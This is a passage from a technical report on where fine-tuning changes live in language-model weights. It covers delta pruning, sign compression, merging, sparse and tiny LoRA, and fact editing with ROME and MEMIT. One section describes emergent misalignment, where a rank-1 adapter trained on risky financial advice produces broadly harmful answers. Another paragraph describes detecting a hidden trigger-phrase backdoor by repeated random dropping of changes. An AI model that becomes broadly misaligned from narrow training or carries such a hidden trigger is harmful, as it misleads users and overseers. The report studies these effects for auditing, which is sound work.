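| 30% | 0 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
| 60% | 0 | 32.0 | 32.5 |

The ranking from 2023 is reversed. The last column uses Wanda, which multiplies the size of each change by the typical size of the input it acts on. That input is the sensitivity of the layer's output to the weight, so Wanda comes closer than size alone to measuring change times sensitivity. At a 50% drop rate, it added seven points.

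The ranking in the 1,000-change example also reverses if the ten large changes act on inputs of 10 instead of 1. The total is then 2.99, and the largest 100 changes account for 2.09 of it. Random dropping is still right on average, but its standard deviation is 1.9.

Very high drop rates cause trouble even when the changes are small. Deng and colleagues dropped 99% of the changes in four mathematics models, and all four scored zero on GSM8K. Multiplying the survivors by 100 is correct on average, but each model gets only one draw. A smaller factor $\gamma/(1-p)$, with $\gamma$ below 1, accepts some bias in return for less noise. The expected squared error is

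$$(1-\gamma)^2 C^2 + \gamma^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2 ,$$

where $C$ is the original total. In the first version of the example, the best factor at a 99% drop rate is about 74, which lowers the typical error from 0.70 to 0.61. In a real 7-billion-parameter model, WizardMath, a tuned factor raised the score from 0 to 35.6, against 54.9 without pruning.

As a second repair, Deng and colleagues added a penalty during training on the distance each weight moved, similar to the one that had restored the small learned grafts in RoBERTa. On a sentiment task, BERT, a small language model, then kept 88.2% accuracy after 99% of its weight changes were removed, compared with 51.0% when trained without the penalty. Training can thus make the changes easier or harder to prune while leaving the model's skill before pruning almost the same.

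### Keeping only the signs

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept every change but threw away its individual size. For each weight matrix they stored only the signs of the changes and one number:

$$\hat\Delta = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}|\Delta_{ij}| ,$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the dimensions of the matrix. The average size is the value of $\alpha$ that minimizes the squared error. They then adjusted each $\alpha$ so that the compressed model's logits matched those of the fine-tuned one on 800 short pieces of web text. A change then takes one bit instead of sixteen.

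In the first version of the 1,000-change example, $\alpha$ is 0.00119 and the total is exact, even though each large change shrinks by a factor of 17. When the large changes have inputs of 10, the same method gives a total of 1.30 instead of 2.99.

Real models fall in between. Llama 2 7B scored 13.57 on GSM8K, its chat version scored 22.74, and the compressed chat version scored 20.24, recovering 73% of the gain. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the compressed version recovered 94%. Without adjusting $\alpha$, recovery was only 51% and 34%, so the scale matters a good deal. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) also found that slight errors in $\alpha$ can hurt performance.

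Shiromani's experiment did the reverse of BitDelta. It kept the sizes of the weight changes but scrambled their signs, and most of the effect was lost. Together, the two results suggest that the behavior depends more on the pattern of directions across many weights than on exactly how far each weight moved. Adam probably helps BitDelta, because its steps are similar in size and so leave less variation in size to discard.

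Some reported successes are weaker than they look. On four general benchmarks, the Llama 2 base model averaged 60.53, the chat model 59.81 and BitDelta 59.88. Discarding the whole task vector, which leaves the base model, would also have preserved the chat model's score. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, gave each row or column of a matrix its own scale. Their compressed versions of three newer models averaged slightly higher than the originals on five general tests (70.23 against 69.26 for Llama 3.1 8B). They did not score the base models, so the averages can't show how much of the post-training survived.

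### Compression in 2025 and 2026

Later work compressed the older models' task vectors much further. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) rounds the changes to 4 bits, drops most of them at random, and rescales the rest by a smaller factor than DARE does. It compressed the task vectors of three 13-billion-parameter models by a factor of 133, and their average score rose slightly, from 50.94 to 52.05. It also takes the size of the changes into account, per layer rather than per entry, by keeping more entries in layers where the changes vary more. This added 0.6 points in a test on eight image classifiers. *ImPart* (2025) varies the drop rate by singular direction instead of by layer, dropping fewer entries from directions with large singular values.

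The same work compared random and size-based pruning with 97% of the changes gone:

| 13-billion-parameter model | Unpruned | Random, rescaled | Keep the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.3 | 46.7 | 3.1 |
| Programming | 58.5 | 53.9 | 47.6 |
| Chat (TruthfulQA) | 47.0 | 36.3 | 38.3 |

Pruning by size does better than the other rule only on chat. But the Llama 2 13B base model scored 36.9 on TruthfulQA in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so both rules may have kept little of what chat training added.

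These models had only light fine-tuning by current standards. *D-QRELO* (2026) tested models with much heavier SFT and larger weight changes, including recent Qwen3 versions. Random, size-based and low-rank pruning lost between 36% and 86% of performance, and BitDelta also did markedly worse than in its original tests. The paper's own method, which stores the signs of the changes and then a low-rank correction for the remaining error, kept about 94%. It is therefore unsafe to assume that 90% of a modern SFT model's changes are dispensable. RL often changes weights far less, and the formula suggests that its changes should tolerate random dropping better if they push outputs in a consistent direction.

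### Methods that discard small changes and work

Random dropping is weak evidence that the size of a weight change doesn't matter at all. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) pruned the weight differences of agents trained with RL. Keeping only the smallest entries made task success collapse at every fraction tested.

The best-known merging method that discards small changes is TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*. It has three steps:

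1. In each task vector, keep the largest entries, by default 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive and the negative changes across models and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average only the remaining changes that have that sign.

Suppose fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.02 in one model and lowered it by 0.001 in two others. The plain average of the three changes is 0.006. TIES drops the two small changes and keeps 0.02.

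Yadav and colleagues first tested single models. Across eleven tasks, models that kept only the largest 20% of their changes performed about as well as models that kept them all. Reversing the signs of these large changes severely hurt performance, while reversing the signs of the other 80% had little effect. The fine-tuning had trained only small vectors that rescale the models' internal signals, which have far fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning changes. A few large changes may well matter more when so few parameters are trained.

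For merging, the trimming step made only a small difference. Without it, the average score fell from 74.5 to 73.0 for merged T5 models and from 70.7 to 70.6 for merged rescaling vectors. Yu and colleagues later merged an instruction-following model with a mathematics model. The merged model scored 15.8 on GSM8K with TIES and 66.3 with plain addition. Randomly dropping changes before applying TIES raised the TIES score to 36.2. They attribute this gain to TIES no longer discarding small changes that mattered.

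*CRANE* (Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues, May 2026) offers better support for trimming. The method aims to give a programming agent the planning ability of Qwen3's "Thinking" model and the tidy tool use of its "Instruct" model. It subtracts the Instruct weights from the Thinking weights, discards the smaller half of the changes in each tensor and doubles the rest. It then sets each component's strength using a score based on change times sensitivity, and removes directions that would disturb the format of tool calls.

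On 195 programming exercises, the 30-billion-parameter Instruct model solved 46.7% on the first attempt and the Thinking model 34.9%. TIES and plain addition both reached 47.2%, and CRANE reached 66.2%. CRANE's score fell to 60.5% without the trimming step, 57.4% without the component scores, and 51.3% without the format protection. But leaving out trimming also raised the share of exercises solved on all three attempts from 44.1% to 46.2%.

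Even the loss of 5.7 points doesn't show that the small changes were harmful, because omitting the trimming step also omits the doubling of the larger changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, the larger half holds about 80% of their summed size, and doubling brings that to 160%. CRANE then shrinks the whole edit, which explains why an overshoot that ruined Yu and colleagues' model does no harm here. Without trimming and doubling, the edit may have moved the model too little toward the Thinking model. Keeping a random half of the changes and doubling it would help to separate this explanation from the possibility that the small changes were harmful.

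Merging also has a different goal from compression. A small change may help the model it came from but still be worth discarding in a merge, because it dilutes a larger change from another model. The success of TIES or CRANE is therefore weak evidence that small changes did nothing in the original models.

### How much redundancy means

When a behavior survives random dropping, many different subsets of the changes can produce it, but the remaining changes have to be scaled up. In the example, a random tenth of the changes gives a tenth of the effect, and multiplying those changes by ten restores the full effect. The dropped nine tenths did contribute to the behavior, and the enlarged changes make up for their loss. A model pruned with DARE therefore contains weight values found in neither the base nor the fine-tuned model, and its success does not show that copying the same weights from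 the fine-tuned model into the base model without rescaling would be enough.

The changes aren't equally important either. In the example, each large change contributes 20 times as much as a small one, yet random dropping preserves the total on average. A small, carefully chosen set of changes may also be enough, as the learned grafts in RoBERTa were.

Dropping changes at random also doesn't show which layers produce a behavior. In Zheng and colleagues' programming models, the middle half of the layers accounted for the whole difference in behavior. Dropping 90% of the changes at random would leave about a tenth of the changes in those layers, and rescaling could restore their effect. The result would be the same if the behavior were spread over all 64 layers. Locating a behavior requires reverting or dropping changes in one group of layers at a time.

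Random dropping can still help an auditor who repeats it with different seeds and scores the behavior each time. If a hidden response to a trigger phrase depended on ten changes, a 90% drop would remove all ten in about 35% of runs and enlarge the surviving changes tenfold in the rest. The average score might look normal, but individual scores would vary widely. A behavior spread over many thousands of small changes would score nearly the same in every run.

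## Where the training signal goes in low-rank adapters

Pruning removes weight changes after training, but one can also restrict training to a few parameters from the start and see whether the behavior still appears. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which dates from 2021 and which researchers have since reduced to thirteen trainable parameters. Their results show where in a network training can produce a behavior, but they are weaker evidence about where ordinary training, which can change every weight, would produce it.

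### Two thin matrices

LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and adds a trainable product to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA .$$

$B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or 32, and $\alpha$ is a fixed multiplier. The two factors hold $r(m+n)$ trainable numbers, compared with $mn$ for the full matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter has no effect at first.

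The weight change has rank at most $r$, but it is not sparse. Each entry of $B$ multiplies a whole row of $A$ and adds the result to a row of $W$. In this example, training one entry of $B$ therefore changes 4,096 weights.

The size of an entry in $B$ or $A$ means nothing by itself. For any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $M$,

$$(BM)(M^{-1}A) = BA .$$

With $r = 1$ this is the same rescaling that an attention head's value and output matrices allow. With higher ranks one can also mix the columns of $B$. Suppose a row of $B$ is $(1, 1)$ and the rows of $A$ are $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the adapter adds $a_1 + a_2$ to that row of $W$. If the rows of $A$ become $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_2$, the row of $B$ must become $(1, 0)$ to keep the model the same. An entry that looked as important as its neighbor is now zero, so measurements of an adapter should use the product $BA$, which does not change.

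Freezing $A$ removes this freedom, but the entries of $B$ still depend on the random values in $A$. If a row of $A$ had been twice as large, the matching entries of $B$ would need to be only half as large to produce the same weight update.

### Random entries and chosen entries

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, asked whether it matters which entries of an adapter are trained when the number of trained entries is fixed. They froze $A$, because changing it has no effect while $B$ is zero, then trained a fixed number of entries in $B$ and left the others at zero. With 1,600 trainable entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 61.2% on GSM8K when all of them were in $B$, and 9.3% when some were in $A$.

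In one version, they picked the entries at random. In the other, they ran 50 examples through the untrained adapter, averaged each entry's gradient, and kept the entries whose averages had the largest absolute values. An entry scores well only if its gradient is large and keeps the same sign across examples. Averaging the squared gradients instead gave broadly similar results. Scoring took less than ten seconds.

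The table gives accuracy in percent. Within each row, the random and chosen sets have the same number of entries, which ranges from 5,000 to 100,000 across rows.

| Training | Model | Before | Random | Chosen | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| SFT on general instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| RL on GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
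| RL on GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| RL on MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4 | 18.8 | 43.6 | 41.4 |
| RL on MATH | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| SFT on GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.5 | 13.2 | 64.3 | 61.4 |
| SFT on GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 62.1 | 62.9 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| SFT on GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 81.4 |

Sehanobish and Lovering's main contrast, shown in the first five rows, is between SFT and RL. Under SFT, random entries did about as well as chosen ones. Under RL, base models learned almost nothing with random entries, while 10,000 chosen entries, about 0.05% of $B$, matched the full adapter. Changing the budget and raising $\alpha$ to as much as 4,096 did not help the random sets.

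The last four rows don't fit the contrast between SFT and RL. When the SFT data were GSM8K problems, random placement failed on two of three models, including the one with the most dramatic RL result. This may be partly because the budget was smaller, at 5,000 entries instead of 50,000 or more. Under RL, random placement worked nearly as well as anything else on an instruction-tuned Llama. Placement can clearly matter a great deal, but whether a model is trained with SFT or RL doesn't predict when it will. The task and the starting model seem to matter at least as much.

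The jump from 9.5% to 64.2% also needs careful interpretation, because an appendix table lists the same untrained model at 44.5%. Answer formatting may explain the discrepancy. The grader counts only answers that follow a fixed marker, so a base model that omits the marker scores nothing for a correct solution. If formatting is the cause, much of the jump comes from learning to use the marker. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 79.3%, so its smaller gain is less likely to be affected by formatting, and random placement failed on that model too.

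### Why the random sets failed

The proposed explanation is that gradients accumulate across steps under SFT but mostly cancel under RL. On MATH problems, SFT gradients at successive steps pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.85 across three Qwen models. Under RL, successive gradients were nearly orthogonal, with similarities between −0.03 and 0.04. When Sehanobish and Lovering summed the gradients over steps, 81% to 93% of the gradient remained under SFT and 18% to 28% under RL. On this account, nearly any set of entries can receive a consistent signal under SFT, while only a few entries receive one under RL.

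One of the paper's measurements does not fit this explanation. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model's RL gradients agreed fairly well from step to step (0.41), and 78% remained after they were summed, but random placement still failed.

The distances the entries moved are also evidence against part of the account. Under RL, the chosen entries within a trained adapter had 1.4 to 2.1 times the average squared movement of random ones, so they moved only about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far. The gap could have been far wider if the random entries had mostly stepped back and forth. Over the 2,000 steps of a run, an entry that Adam always moves in the same direction travels about 45 times as far as one whose direction is random at each step. Under SFT, the chosen entries moved only about half to two thirds as far as random ones.

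Sensitivity is the better explanation. The top 0.05% of entries held 8% to 15% of the squared gradient, which makes their typical gradient about 13 to 17 times the average. Multiply that by the slightly longer distance and each chosen entry has perhaps 15 to 25 times the first-order effect of a random one. Nearly all of the advantage comes from the gradient. This is rough, because the gradients come from the start of training and from a supervised loss on correct solutions, even where RL did the training afterward. (The chosen sets thus had the benefit of 50 worked solutions that the random sets never saw.)

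Cancellation plays a different role. If an entry's gradient averages out to nearly zero, moving that entry does little for the average reward, but Adam still moves it because its steps are similar in size across entries.

### Similar movement, different output

A comparison of separately trained models makes the same point more directly. Sehanobish and Lovering trained Qwen models on MATH with RL, using random or chosen entries, and recorded how far the trained weights had moved and how much the next-token predictions had changed on 100 test problems. The random sets moved the weights by similar amounts and hardly altered the predictions:

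| KL divergence from the untrained model | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Chosen entries | 0.324 | 0.339 | 0.145 |

The ratios range from 18 to 81. Since KL divergence is roughly quadratic in small changes, the logits probably shifted 4 to 9 times as much. The measurement covers only the problem text, not the models' answers, but models so close to the original probably learned little.

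In the base Qwen models, 70% to 98% of the entries chosen for training were in the first five layers. Sehanobish and Lovering compared the trained and untrained models using the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens it would predict there. The predictions differed most in the later layers. An auditor who compared internal signals and searched the layer with the biggest difference for the parameters that caused it would have looked in the wrong part of the network.

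The location varied by model. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, 77% to 81% of the chosen entries belonged to the value and output matrices of the attention heads, which hold only 8% of the entries in $B$. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, just 18% were in the early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 92% were in the second matrix of the MLPs. The individual entries were even less stable. Adding noise to $A$ as large as $A$ itself replaced about half of the top 10,000, because the gradient of an entry in $B$ depends on the row of $A$ that it multiplies. The preferred layers and matrix types stayed much the same from one random $A$ to another, which suggests that they reflect the model, but the particular entries chosen depend largely on the adapter.

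### Thirteen numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further down. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the leading singular directions of each frozen matrix and trains only how to recombine them:

$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top .$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W_0$, keeping only the top two directions. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Only the numbers $v_1$ to $v_u$ are trainable, and all the matrices in the model can share them.

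Training 13 parameters (26 bytes in bfloat16) with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Training the same 13 parameters with SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and SFT reached 84%.

These headline figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit. In another of their setups, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, 91.8% after training 13 numbers and 91.7% after full fine-tuning, so there was little to gain. The average over six mathematics tests is more informative. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 numbers and to 55.2 with full fine-tuning, so training 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the full gain. For a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, training 196 numbers achieved only 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

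TinyLoRA's thirteen trainable numbers can change far more than thirteen weights. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which uses a version of the same method, describes how a single shared list of numbers enters every attention and MLP matrix of every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, that is 196 matrices, and the update can alter every entry in them. TinyLoRA therefore shows that a useful change can be described with very few numbers even when it is spread across every layer of the model.

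Sharing numbers across matrices may also explain why random directions worked for Morris and colleagues under RL when random entries failed for Sehanobish and Lovering. The gradient of a shared number sums contributions from all 196 matrices, so some of the noise can average out, while the gradient of an entry of $B$ comes only from its own row. The models also differed, since most of the TinyLoRA models had already learned to follow instructions.

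Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training mainly changes its style, such as by making answers longer. To explain the gap between RL and SFT, they argue that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per sampled answer, almost all of it relevant, whereas SFT also trains the model to fit the incidental wording of its examples. They point out that SFT on the model's own answers might behave differently. That comparison would be needed to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the text's source.

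Other studies of minimal training have broadly similar results. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. *Bits That Count* distinguishes eliciting an ability that a model already has from teaching it a new one, and finds that a few bits of information from a single example can often elicit much of an existing ability. The results for random parameters are in some tension with the failures on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but "up to half" describes the most favorable cases, and Sehanobish and Lovering's failures were mostly on base models learning mathematics.

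### One direction and broad misbehavior

At rank 1, an adapter is a single column $b$ times a single row $a$. For an input $x$, it computes one number, $a \cdot x$, and adds that multiple of $b$ to the output. The input changes how much of $b$ the adapter adds, but not the direction.

A single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) credits this finding to Turner and colleagues (2025) and Soligo and colleagues (2025). Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced it in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They trained a rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model grade the answers. The rate of coherent but harmful answers jumped soon after training began.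 They found no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests, so the adapter did not simply switch off the model's safeguards.

One fixed direction can't encode many different ways of misbehaving, so the frozen layers after the adapter must produce most of that behavior using computations they already perform.

Rao and colleagues also looked for the abrupt turn in the direction of the adapter's vectors that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw a turn at around step 200 of the first round of training on risky advice. When they then trained on safe advice, the harmful answers dropped away, but no comparable turn appeared.

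The behavioral result also needed a control for answer length. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky training did not bring the harmful answers back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how answers are graded. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes work in which the same answers gave substantially different rates under other graders or thresholds.

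Some evidence suggests that the direction of the weight updates is not arbitrary. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* compared models trained on different narrow tasks and found that their weight updates pointed in similar directions, and that blends of the models remained harmful. This similarity makes a common mechanism more likely, but it cannot show that only the adapted matrices would work, because training could not change any others.

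### Intruder dimensions

Even when LoRA and full fine-tuning reach the same accuracy, they leave different marks on the weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of each matrix before and after training. After full fine-tuning, each of the strongest directions still closely matched one from the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest matched none of them. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. Formally, a singular vector $y_j$ of the trained matrix is an intruder if

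$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon ,$$

where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold.

A vector can be nearly perpendicular to every $x_i$ even though together they span the whole space. For example, a direction spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular vectors has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each. A low-rank adapter can change the matrix along only a few directions, and if it makes a large change along one that was not prominent in the original matrix, that direction becomes one of the top singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix.

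In Llama 2 7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256. An adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none. Practitioners usually raise $\alpha$ along with the rank, but when Shuttleworth and colleagues held it at 8, intruders appeared at every rank they tried.

They then tested what the intruders do. In each matrix they took the strongest intruder, with singular value $\sigma$ and singular vectors $u$ and $v$, and scaled its strength by a factor $\lambda$:

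$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\, u v^\top .$$

For a Llama model trained on mathematics, setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 lowered test accuracy by 0.1% but removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on ordinary text since fine-tuning. For RoBERTa trained to spot duplicate questions, setting $\lambda$ to 0.7 also removed a third of the forgetting and left accuracy unchanged. Weakening neighboring directions from the original matrix made forgetting worse, so the benefit came specifically from weakening the intruders.

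In these models, the intruders were among the most conspicuous features of the trained weights, but they contributed more to a side effect than to the skill. Accuracy can miss small changes, as it did for the chart-reading CLIP model, so a continuous score might show that the intruders contribute more to the skill than 0.1% suggests. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning after one task, even with intruders. But LoRA forgot more when they trained RoBERTa on one task at high learning rates, which produced many intruders, and when they trained it on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter before starting the next.

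### Where a behavior can start and where training put it

If an adapter on one matrix is enough to produce a behavior, training was limited to changes in that matrix, and the rest of the model could turn one of them into the behavior. With every weight trainable, the behavior might have come from different changes. In RoBERTa, for example, changes to the bias terms alone could have produced the skill, but ordinary training produced it another way.

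Zhu and colleagues argued that ordinary RL updates tend to avoid the principal directions of each weight matrix. In TinyLoRA, Morris and colleagues restricted RL updates to the two leading directions and still recovered much of the gain. RL can evidently improve a model through these directions, even if Zhu and colleagues are right that its updates usually avoid them.

On MATH, Sehanobish and Lovering's 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% with a sparse adapter of 50,000 entries chosen by squared gradient and 74.6% with full LoRA. The KL divergence between those two models was 0.180, higher than the 0.154 between the sparse model and the untrained one. The two adapters reached similar scores by changing the model's predictions in different ways.

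They also took finished LoRA adapters and set entries of $B$ to zero, which this report calls reversion. In all four cases, zeroing the highest-scoring entries first hurt accuracy more than zeroing random ones, by up to 12.2 points where training had gained 21.6, so high-scoring entries do matter in an ordinary adapter. But when they ranked the 7-billion-parameter model's entries by average gradient, the gap between the two orders peaked, at 7.8 points, only after they had zeroed 75% of the entries. A set of 50,000 is about 0.1% of the entries. Full LoRA had apparently spread its gain over far more entries than are needed when only a few are trained.

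Finding where full fine-tuning put a behavior requires the fully fine-tuned model. Reverting that model's changes to the matrix where the small adapter worked, and copying those changes into the base model, would show whether full fine-tuning used that matrix too. A model that its developer trained with an adapter is an exception, because all its changes lie in the adapted matrices. Subtracting $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ from each of these matrices recovers the base model, apart from rounding.

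## Locating a fact and editing it at different layers

An auditor looks for the part of a finished weight change that matters, whereas researchers doing model editing choose which weights to change beforehand. They find the layers where a model seems to recall a fact, then change the weights there so that the model gives a different answer. These edits often succeed, but edits to layers that seem to play little part in recalling the fact succeed about as often.

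### Tracing a fact through the network

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model will usually continue with "Seattle". To find the internal signals that carry this fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching that compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves the residual stream at every token and layer.
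2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back the clean vector at one token and one layer. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

The effect of that one vector is the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowered this probability from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one vector raised it to 40%, that vector's effect would be 39.9 percentage points.

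Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single vector recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest recovery at layer 15 on the subject's last token. Vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as one would expect just before the model answers. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention heads in later layers copy them to the end of the prompt.

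### Writing "Paris" into one matrix

To test this account on the weights themselves, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a lookup table that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs one key and one value:

- The key $k_*$ is the input that $W$ receives at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end with those words.
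- The value $v_*$ comes from gradient descent, which searches for an output that makes "Paris" likely. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.

The edited matrix is then

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ summarizes the inputs that $W$ receives on ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other input $k$, the output moves by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, and $C^{-1}$ keeps this factor small for most ordinary text.

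The edit is a rank-one change to a single matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this form can help identify the edited layer. An auditor who also has the original model can find the layer by subtracting one model's weights from the other's, since only the edited matrix differs.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits at around layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified, carried over best to rephrased prompts. This seemed to confirm the tracing results, although Meng and colleagues conjectured that any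 of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends the method to thousands of facts at once. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, tracing pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8. MEMIT calculates what the residual stream should contain after layer 8 and divides the required change among the six layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, so the shares are about equal. MEMIT spreads the change across layers because earlier evidence suggested that smaller weight changes make edits more robust.

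After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompts were rephrased. The success rate on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. The performance of ROME, which edits one fact at a time, began to deteriorate at 32 edits, and after 10,000 it succeeded only 50.2% of the time.

### Tracing one fact at a time

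The tracing and editing results matched when averaged across facts. But when Hase and colleagues traced individual facts in GPT-J, they found many whose strongest effects lay outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts with strong tracing effects at layer 6.

To test this, they took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one separately at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score,

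$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 51%, the score is 0.49/0.98, or 0.5. For each layer they also computed the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects there were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

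That first figure is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Scores on rephrased prompts varied more, and the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of that variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, so tracing was a weak predictor even when layer choice left most of the variance unexplained.

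The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when Hase and colleagues deleted internal signals instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

### Making the edit resemble the tracing

One possible explanation is that tracing and editing are different tasks. Tracing restores the true answer to a noisy prompt, whereas ROME makes the model give a false answer to a clean one. Hase and colleagues therefore built four variants of the editing problem that were closer to tracing. They tested each variant with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers that limited how much any weight could change. The table illustrates the variants with the Space Needle, and its ranges cover the four methods.

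| Editing problem | Goal | Variance explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | Make "Paris" likely | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run likely | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Seattle" unlikely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Seattle" even likelier | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
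| Fact Forcing | Make "Seattle" likely although the subject is noisy | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

Hase and colleagues report that the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. (The 20 results in their appendix average about 61%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

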